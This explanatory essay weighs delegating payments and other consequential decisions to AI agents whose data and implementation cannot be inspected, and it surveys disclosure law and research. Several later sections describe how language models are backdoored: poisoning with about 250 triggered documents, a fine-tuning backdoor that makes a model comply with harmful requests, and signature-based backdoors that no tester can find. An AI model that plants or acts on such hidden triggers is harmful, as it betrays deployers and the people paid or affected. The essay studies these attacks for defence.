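# Whether to hand decisions and actions to AI systems whose training data and implementation cannot be inspected

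## What is being handed over, and the argument against it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns learned from its training text. People and organisations now also use these models to approve expenses, change software and pay suppliers. Delegation means letting a system make decisions or act without a person deciding each case. People who delegate to a model usually did not choose its training data, cannot inspect how its makers built it or run it, and do not write all the text it acts on. Some people conclude that nobody in that position should delegate a decision that could do serious harm. Whether they are right depends on what control, inspection and testing can each achieve, and on who bears the consequences of a mistake.

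A building firm, for example, might let an agent (a language model that uses tools repeatedly to carry out a task) handle accounts payable, the office routine of checking and paying suppliers' invoices. The agent described in Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the amounts and dates, matches the sender against the firm's list of vendors, suggests an account for each line and writes a draft. It posts nothing to the books until a person approves. A system from Ramp, a payment software company, automates more steps. It can turn a draft into a bill by itself if the policy checks pass and its past coding of that vendor's bills was accurate. The bill then goes to the firm's human approvers. For eligible invoices, the system afterwards creates a virtual card for the exact amount, enters the card details in the vendor's payment portal on the due date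 and matches the transaction to the bill, with no manual step. According to Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, some enterprises already run parts of accounts payable from end to end with minimal human intervention.

One such invoice involves several parties. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, in this case OpenAI, whose models Microsoft's agent uses through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. (A developer that also runs its model for customers is a provider as well.) Microsoft is a deployer because it uses someone else's model in its own product, and the building firm is a deployer because it uses that product in its office. The user is the bookkeeper who gives the agent its task. The affected person is, say, a self-employed plasterer who is waiting to be paid and has never heard of the agent.

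OpenAI knows what went into the model's training. Microsoft knows the instructions it wrote for the agent and how the agent did when Microsoft tested it on hundreds of invoice scenarios. The bookkeeper sees the agent's progress and stated reasons in a side panel, and later a timeline of every step. The firm's administrators decide which records the agent may read or change. None of this lets them inspect the training data or the inside of the model. The plasterer sees whether he was paid. But he wrote the invoice, so part of the text the model acts on comes from him, not the firm.

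### How developers make a model, and what turns it into an agent

A language model is a neural network, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the network, which assigns a probability at each point to every possible next fragment. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training code then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes rules about grammar or invoices into the network. Any ability it has to handle an invoice comes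 from weights that lowered the penalty on other text and happen to support that task too.

A model fresh from pre-training continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Developers therefore post-train it by adjusting the weights further with examples of good answers and with ratings or automatic scores of the model's own attempts. Here, training data includes both the pre-training text and these later examples and ratings. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

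After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed until the developer replaces them. To serve the model, a company loads the weights onto its machines and feeds in text. The model returns probabilities for the next fragment of text. The serving software usually picks a fragment at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the choice is random, the same invoice can get different answers. Filters may block some requests or replies, and a router may send easy requests to a cheaper model. The implementation consists of the training code, the weights and the serving software.

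The direct input is the text that goes into the model. It begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a provider or deployer places before the user's request and that the user often doesn't see. The request follows, along with any pages or files the software retrieves, notes it kept from earlier sessions, and results that tools return. For the building firm, the direct input is Microsoft's instructions, the vendor list, the transaction history and the plasterer's PDF, all of which reach the model as text.

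A chatbot stops after it replies, and a person decides whether to act on the reply. The programmer Willison (2025) defines agents as language models that call tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model produces text in a fixed format that names a tool, such as a vendor search, and what to search for. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then runs again on the longer text and names the next tool, and the loop continues until the model produces a final message or the software stops it. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), people oversee agents less closely than chatbots, which increases the risk that an agent will act on a misreading of what someone wants.

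*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, represents the whole arrangement as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model, H the surrounding software (the "harness"), E the environment in which actions take effect, and U the person or institution that delegates. The review deliberately excludes affected people from U because they bear consequences without having delegated anything. The notation also helps prevent the common confusion of a model's capability with its authority, since a strong model may have no authority to act and a firm can give a weak one its bank credentials.

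### Advising, deciding and acting

AI systems can have different degrees of authority. A system advises when it proposes an answer and a person settles the question. It decides when its output settles the question, and it acts when it directly changes something in the world. According to Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense approvals, analytics*, Ramp's agent for employee expenses can either approve low-risk expenses by itself or give the human approver a recommendation with reasons. An agent that enters card details in a vendor's portal is acting.

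The boundaries between advice, decisions and actions are less clear in practice. An agent that filters out the plasterer's invoice because it seems to break the firm's intake rules has moved no money, but it has decided that he won't be paid for now. Ramp keeps a log of such cases, but its email notification about skipped and filtered documents is off by default. Advice can also become a decision by habit. A bookkeeper who approves two hundred drafts in a morning formally makes each decision, but may barely check the drafts. Bengio and colleagues describe "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, and Zhu and Cai add that requests for approval may come too often, or only after the choice that mattered.

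*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Of the respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said that their organisation was scaling AI agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. McKinsey defined agents as systems, built on large general-purpose models, that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. The percentages count respondents (595 from large organisations, 1,035 from smaller ones), who judged for themselves whether their organisation was "scaling" agents. They don't distinguish firms whose agents write test code from firms whose agents pay suppliers.

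Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports figures on actions rather than firms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from its customers' traffic. The study defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, a wider definition than McKinsey's.

- In 73 percent of the calls a person appeared to be involved in some way.
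- In 80 percent the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement of human approval.
- In 0.8 percent the action appeared irreversible, for example an email to a customer.

Eight in a thousand is still about 8,000 actions in this sample alone. The figures are also less certain than they look, because Anthropic saw single calls, not the systems its customers had built around them. The count would miss a later human check or a damaging sequence of calls that each look harmless. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often reverse a bad change, so the low share of irreversible actions may not hold for payments or medical records.

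The study also measured how supervision changes with experience. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The interruption rates are consistent with that interpretation but don't measure how many errors users missed. In FedScoop's *Agentic AI is coming to government faster than its guardrails*, Jason Truppi, the founder of a software company, describes a similar shift in public agencies, from using AI to present information to using it to start actions.

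### Control, inspection, understanding and evidence

People who say that they do or do not trust such a system often confuse four things. Someone controls a system if they can set or change what determines its behaviour, such as its training data, weights and system prompt. They can inspect it if they can read those things. They understand it if they can explain why it gave one output and not another, and can predict what it would do in a new case. They have evidence that it works if it has done well enough, in tests or in use, to justify expecting it to work in the next case.

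A company can easily have one of these without the others. OpenAI has a great deal of control over its models, yet Bengio and colleagues write that the inner workings of models in general remain poorly understood. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a firm that uses one can inspect every number in it. But the firm did not choose the training data, and it will not find out why the model misfiled an invoice by reading the numbers.

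Moore (2026), in *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare*, separates auditing what an agent produced from understanding how the system works. He writes that customers of a commercial agent typically cannot control or fully inspect its system prompts, model routing, context handling, retry rules, hidden safety mechanisms or updates. A customer can have a complete record of the agent's outputs and still know nothing about these. The timeline in Microsoft's side panel is a useful record of this kind.

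Evidence can also exist where the rest is missing. The building firm could have the bookkeeper and the agent process the same 2,000 invoices separately and compare the results. It would learn the agent's error rate on those invoices without seeing the model's weights. It would be less certain how the agent would handle the next invoice. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its performance in real use.

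The word "control" is also ambiguous. The building firm has no say in what the model is, but its administrators assign the agent's permissions and can switch it off. The argument against delegation concerns control over the causes of the system's behaviour, which permissions and an off switch do not provide.

### The argument in two versions

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The people who delegate have no control over the model's training data.
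2. They have no control over its implementation.
3. They have only partial control over its direct inputs.
4. Nobody should give a system power over consequential decisions without control over what determines its behaviour.
5. So nobody in this position should delegate consequential decisions to such a system.

A consequential decision is one with serious or hard-to-reverse effects on money, health, liberty, work, benefits or safety. The premises about data, implementation and inputs are factual, and they are strong because together they cover everything a model's output depends on apart from the random draw. The user therefore could not control the output through anything else. *The Need for Trustworthy AI* (2023) illustrates the worry with a chatbot that recommends a hotel to a traveller, who cannot tell whether it did so because the hotel suits him or because the chatbot's maker took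 a kickback.

Step 4, the control principle, is a claim about what people ought to do, so no measurement of a model could confirm it. People who defend it often shift from "control" to "inspect", which makes the principle much less demanding, because an auditor can inspect a system on someone else's behalf.

The strong version of the argument applies the control principle without qualification and rules out all consequential delegation, even to a system with a good test record. A short note from June 2024, *don't delegate decisions to LLMs*, already took this position. Under the strong version, the building firm may let the agent draft invoices, but a person decides whether to pay whenever the sum matters to the firm or the supplier.

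In the weak version, evidence and the ability to undo mistakes replace control as the limit on how much to delegate. Zhu and Cai defend a similar position, which they call "justified delegation". They would widen what an agent may do only where evidence supports five things: the provenance of what it works with, limits on its authority, the detection of failures, safe recovery and well-judged human control. They offer this as a heuristic, not a law or a score. The building firm might then let the agent pay repeat invoices from known vendors below a ceiling, using a card that holds the exact sum, and send any change of bank details to the bookkeeper. Moore similarly holds that relying on a system one cannot fully inspect may be "entirely reasonable" for low-risk tasks. He wants a much higher threshold for consequential decisions but doesn't say where it lies.

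Both versions forbid delegation when nobody has usable evidence about a type of decision and nobody can undo a mistake. They differ on serious decisions that are well tested or whose mistakes can be repaired, and much depends on who judges whether a mistake has been repaired. If the agent wrongly sets the plasterer's invoice aside, the firm can pay him six weeks late and regard the matter as closed, but he may have missed his rent by then.

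## Training data: who chooses it and what outsiders can learn about it

The argument against delegation begins with the claim that people who delegate have no control over the model's training data. This is true of the building firm and partly true of the developer, whose staff choose sources and write rules for sorting them but rarely pick out individual documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to about 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and predicts. Somebody reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need roughly 1,500 years to read that much, and these models were small by commercial standards. The developer therefore meets the control principle if control over the sources and sorting rules is enough, but not if the principle requires control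 over every document, and almost everyone else fails it either way.

### From collected text to rated answers

The developer first decides what to collect. Much of the text comes from crawlers, programs that copy web pages. Developers also license archives, reuse what customers type into their products and pay people to write new material. Any collection has gaps, so a model trained on few Portuguese builders' invoices will probably make more mistakes with them, and nobody at a building firm that uses it will know that in advance. Website owners can sell access to their sites or ask developers not to crawl them, but people whose writing ended up on someone else's site usually have no say.

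Developers then filter the data. Software removes duplicates, spam and illegal material, and may also score each page for quality and drop the low scorers. The developer's engineers set the cut-off. A score that favours polished prose could keep accounting textbooks but discard trade forums where plasterers complain about late payment. Filters can also prevent harm. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an advocacy group that campaigns for disclosure, argues that removing certain texts is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outsiders who know nothing about the data cannot tell whether a developer has removed those texts.

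The developer then decides how much of the training text to draw from each source. If a share w₁ comes from one source, w₂ from another and so on, training lowers the average

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

where L₁ is the average prediction penalty on text from source 1. Doubling a source's share doubles the contribution that mistakes on it make to the total, so training works harder to avoid them. Suppose that American text has by far the largest share. The model may then read "03/04" on the plasterer's invoice as March 4 when he meant 3 April, and the draft will have a due date a month too early.

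Developers also add synthetic data, which is text generated by a model, such as practice problems with worked answers. The developer's staff choose that model and write its instructions, and a model trained on its output can pick up its habits. For example, a model trained on ten thousand synthetic invoices that all put the tax on the last line would learn to look for it there, and would make mistakes on real invoices that put it elsewhere.

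Last, the developer chooses the examples and ratings for post-training. Its staff write guidelines for the raters, who are often contractors, and design the automatic scores. These choices probably affect delegated decisions most directly, because they teach the model what to do when, for example, an invoice has no order number. The model could ask, guess or set the invoice aside, and raters who prefer finished answers to questions will reward guessing. Deployers can sometimes fine-tune a finished model, training it a little further on their own examples, which gives them control over the last and smallest portion of the data.

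### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, 20 of them about data. The data indicators cover, for example, the five largest sources for each way of acquiring data, the instructions given to people who produce data, and the mix of languages in the data. The average score across all indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, a little above the 2023 average of 37. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

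Part of the fall comes from changes in the Index itself. The researchers revised the indicators for the first time, made several of them harder to satisfy, and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies that submitted no report. Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that 30 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent a year earlier. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so some of the fall in scores reflects companies putting less effort into the Index.

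Nine companies were scored in both 2024 and 2025, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while IBM and Writer scored higher. The indicators were also harder in 2025, so the scores do not show exactly how much less these companies disclosed. But some clearly withdrew information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computation and energy its training used, but it did not do so in 2025.

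IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A company can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business. On data, labour and computing, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the rest. Business customers may be asking for this information and getting it, or companies with less to protect may be choosing that market. A company that publishes a model's weights does not necessarily publish its data. DeepSeek and Alibaba both offer open-weight models and scored 32 and 26.

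According to Wan and colleagues, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. This matters to anyone who relies on test scores, because a high score on a published invoice-reading test is much less impressive if the test and its answers were in the training data.

### The European summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using an official template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must give the types of content and their size within broad ranges, list the large public datasets, and describe private ones. For scraped material, it must name its crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10 percent of internet domains by the template's count (for small and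 medium-sized companies, the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower). It must also declare any user data and synthetic data and describe how it removed illegal content. To protect trade secrets, the template requires less detail for some sources than for others.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

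The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's marking scheme, which has 242 metrics ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI). The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade covers whether people can find and understand the summary well enough to exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. The grades have no official standing, and they don't measure whether a summary meets the building firm's needs. A summary that is excellent for a novelist looking for her books could be useless to someone who wants to automate payments.

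In August 2026, a few days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave the summaries typical grades of C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Most providers reported using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not give the version, so nobody could look up which pages it held. No provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template requires them to list domains. Some wording committed providers to very little. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a measure for filtering illegal content.

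By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Both numbers had roughly doubled since August, so the share of models without a summary changed little, from about 34 percent to 37 percent. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some models on it may share a summary with a closely related model. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

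The best grades went mostly to small and fully open models, whose developers release the training data along with the weights. The leading commercial models did much worse, as this selection from the December table shows.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
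| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The gap is unsurprising because a developer that has already published its data has nothing left to protect when it fills in the form.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available in the state to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The law lists twelve topics for the summary to cover, including who owns the data, the number of data points, any cleaning or processing, when the data was collected and the use of synthetic data. In December 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to block the law.

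*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that a model is only as good as its training data, and that developers spend heavily on finding sources their rivals don't use. It contends that forcing a company to summarize its data takes away a trade secret without compensation and compels the company to speak, and that the law is too vague about how much detail is enough. It adds that consumers are far more interested in how a model performs than in technical details of its datasets.

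In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case goes on. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely than other speech. He gave the example of a consumer who legitimately wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it, and wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. But he allowed that further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use for important consumer decisions. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims about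 its own datasets too general. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without going to court.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California's position there, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, is that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where biases or limitations might come from. The state's lawyers add that xAI has not identified any specific secret that it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. At the hearing on 18 November 2026 the judges seemed sceptical of xAI, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. One of them, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information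 would end. As of 28 November the court had published no decision. It is only deciding whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions will stay open whichever way it rules, and in the meantime developers still have to publish.

The published summaries give little detail. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. Popular AI points out that an illustrator could not use such summaries to find out whether a model was trained on one of her drawings, and the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

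### Why a complete summary would not predict a decision

Judge Bernal and xAI can both be right about consumers. A good summary of the training data can show a deployer where the data has gaps. If the developer stopped collecting in March, the model has not learned about a tax rate that changed in June. If hardly any of the text is in Portuguese, the firm should test the agent on Portuguese invoices before letting it pay them. The summary helps the firm decide what to test, but the firm can't use it to work out whether the agent will pay a particular plasterer's invoice.

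Nobody can read a large body of training text and work out what model it will produce, mainly because each small adjustment to the weights during training depends on the adjustments before it. Someone who had all the data and the training code could run the training again, if they could afford it, but they would then have to test the new model too. If the starting weights or the order of the documents differed, the new model would probably not match the original in every case.

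A summary also describes sources rather than individual documents, and a handful of documents may be enough to change a model's behavior. Data can also influence a model in ways that no description of its content would mention. Researchers have run experiments on both problems, and how much a deployer should worry about them depends partly on how the problem got into the data.

### Tampering, choices and accidents

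Bad training data can result from tampering by an outsider, a deliberate choice by the developer, or an accident. Disclosure helps most with the developer's choices, such as a political slant in the selection of sources, because the developer knows about them and could describe them. A developer cannot disclose tampering or accidents that it has not noticed. Judge Bernal expected some people to choose or avoid models because of perceived political bias in the data, and thought they were entitled to do so. xAI suspects that the state's real aim is to influence the views that the company's models express, but the judge found nothing in the law's text to support that.

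Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, and for a large model even a tiny percentage is an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In this case, the model would write normally until the trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase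 and 400 to 900 random tokens.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average prediction penalty. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of all its training tokens.

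The formula for shares implies that such a small source should have almost no effect. The poisoning probably works anyway because the trigger occurs nowhere else, so the clean text does little to counteract what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. Either way, a summary that lists the most heavily scraped domains would very probably miss 250 pages on obscure websites.

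The team also took an open model with 6.9 billion weights, resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They then poisoned the fine-tuning of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. In both experiments, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their percentage. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and an attacker might get a job with one, though Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less well.

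These results do not show that anyone can sabotage a commercial model with 250 web pages. The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, while a real attacker would have to get the developer to collect them and then get them past its filters. The leading commercial models are also much larger than any in the experiment. A bookkeeper would notice gibberish, and teaching a model to approve invoices from one particular vendor might take more documents or fewer. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The long post-training of a commercial model might have a similar effect, but the experiments don't settle this. They do undermine the assumption that larger models are safer because they dilute the poison. The building firm's trial on 2,000 invoices would not reveal a backdoor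 unless one of the invoices contained the trigger.

A model can also pick up unwanted behaviour from training data that no attacker has tampered with. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned animals. A developer that generates synthetic data with a flawed model could pass on the flaw in the same way, and a filter that looks for objectionable content would not catch it.

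Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning. It leaves the original weights W₀ as they are and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the strength of the change, and r, the rank, sets how complex the change can be. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers, while full fine-tuning would adjust 16.8 million. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with several animals and a range of ranks, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The transfer was weak at very low ranks, stronger at intermediate ones, and weaker again at high ones. A fondness for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a fondness for eagles at rank 64, while a fondness for dolphins did not transfer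 at all. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared.

The transfer also depended heavily on the system prompt. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in fine-tuning, and in 12.9 percent without it. The researchers found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

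This is strong evidence that the effect is unreliable in small open-weight models, but weaker evidence about commercial ones. Cloud and colleagues got their most dependable results by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI does not publish how that service fine-tunes, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies there. Even if the effect is an artifact of LoRA, it still matters to deployers, who commonly fine-tune with LoRA because it is cheap. A company that fine-tunes an invoice agent on examples from another model would do well to test it with the exact system prompt it will use in deployment, since a different prompt could miss whatever the examples passed on.

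## Implementation: what the provider builds, runs and changes

A deployer that had read every training document would still not know what happens to an invoice after sending it to the provider. Most commercial models run on the provider's machines, so the customer sends text over the internet and gets text back. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that these customers can neither inspect nor change the model's internal states, and that providers release little about how they built it. The building firm controls a few settings at most, so the argument's second premise, that people who delegate have no control over the implementation, is close to true of it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has more control, because they can at least keep a copy and run it on their own hardware.

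### One invoice through a hosted model

If the payables agent sends the plasterer's invoice and its own instructions to a hosted model, the provider's filters may first check the text for forbidden content. An invoice for "explosive charges" at a quarry could trigger a filter, and the agent would get an error or a refusal instead of a draft.

Next, a router picks a machine and sometimes also a model. Customers who connect their own software through the provider's programming interface (API) can often ask for a dated version, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07. People who use a chat page have less choice, and La Malfa and colleagues note that the model behind the page may differ from the one behind the API. Whatever version is named, the customer can't check which weights the machine has loaded. The provider may also have rounded the weights to save memory, for example from 16 binary digits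 each to 4, which can change some answers.

The model then gives every possible next token a score z, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If "approve" scores 2, "hold" scores 1 and nothing else is possible, the software picks "approve" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.5. As T approaches zero, the chance of picking "approve" approaches 100 percent. Answers can still vary in practice, and La Malfa and colleagues cite reports of this happening with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature zero. Rounding is one possible cause. A chip can add numbers in a different order depending on how many other customers' requests it is handling, and rounding can then make the sum slightly different.

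Finally, more software may check the reply, block it or convert it to a required format. The agent receives only the final output.

| Step | What the customer can see | What the customer can fix in place | What the customer can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters | An error or refusal, if a filter blocks the request | Sometimes the strictness | Only how they treat test cases |
| Routing | The model name the provider reports | Often a dated version, until the provider retires it | Nothing directly |
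| Weights | Nothing | Nothing beyond the choice of version | Only indirectly, from many answers |
| Sampling | The text it produced | Temperature and similar settings, on some interfaces | Roughly, by repeating a request |
| Output filters and formatting | The final text | Sometimes the format | The format |

Researchers have designed cryptographic proofs of which model ran, but customers of commercial models don't ordinarily receive one.

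### Behaviour that the maker has hidden

The developer of an AI system can change anything in it, while outsiders who poison training data have to get their documents past the developer. Computer scientists have known for decades how well the maker of a program can hide such a change. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained one method in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The method uses a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into machine instructions.

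Thompson changed a compiler so that when it translated the Unix login program, it added a backdoor that made the program also accept a password he knew. The login program's source code looked clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have found the trick. He therefore made the compiler recognise its own source code too, and add both changes when translating it. He could then delete every trace from the compiler's source, because translating the clean source with the tampered compiler would produce another tampered compiler.

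Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's moral that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." It applies the control principle to all software. Taken literally, it would forbid the building firm to use a spreadsheet or a bank's website, since Thompson said that the same attack could go into any program that handles other programs, and even into the low-level code inside a chip. He also suggested that trusting the people who wrote a program may matter more than trusting a claim that it is clean.

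David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, later worked out a defence. An auditor translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source again. If the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source does not, unless somebody tampered with both compilers in the same way. The check depends on translation giving the same result every time. Training a large model usually gives different results each time, so an auditor cannot check a developer's weights this way.

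A patient expert could still find Thompson's backdoor in the machine instructions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) asked whether the maker of a model could hide a backdoor from any feasible test. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, the method a phone uses to check that an update came from its manufacturer. The signer uses a secret key to produce a signature σ for a message m. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing a valid one without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

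The maker starts with an honest model f and builds a second model, g, that contains the public key. It treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature:

g(x) = the output the maker wants, if σ is a valid signature of m; otherwise g(x) = f(x)

The two models agree on ordinary inputs. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which they differ. Forgery takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts at a common security level, so someone making a billion attempts a second for the age of the universe would have roughly one chance in a trillion of succeeding. The maker can sign a new input at any time. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the backdoor is "non-replicable", meaning a tester who has seen some inputs that activate it still can't make another.

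"Undetectable" is used here in a narrow sense, meaning that no efficient procedure can tell g from f appreciably better than by guessing, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. It also depends on the tester's access. The result for signature-based backdoors covers testers with black-box access, who only send inputs and read outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the backdoor is "not obviously undetectable in any white-box sense", because someone who examined the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. They left open whether a maker could use a natural training procedure to plant a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with the weights.

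*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gets around the white-box problem by scrambling the whole network with cryptographic obfuscation. The scrambled network computes the same outputs, but reading it does not reveal the backdoor or the secret key inside. The result assumes that the maker releases the network in this form. Existing obfuscation methods with guarantees that strong are far too slow for a model with billions of weights, and an ordinary file of weights has no such protection. The proofs show that a clean test record cannot, in principle, rule out a backdoor, though they don't show that anyone has put one in a commercial language model.

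A provider that hosts its own model would hardly need this mathematics. It could add a few lines of code to its serving software to change the reply if the invoice contains a code word, and the customer would see neither those lines nor the model's weights. The cryptographic results matter more for models that people download and examine.

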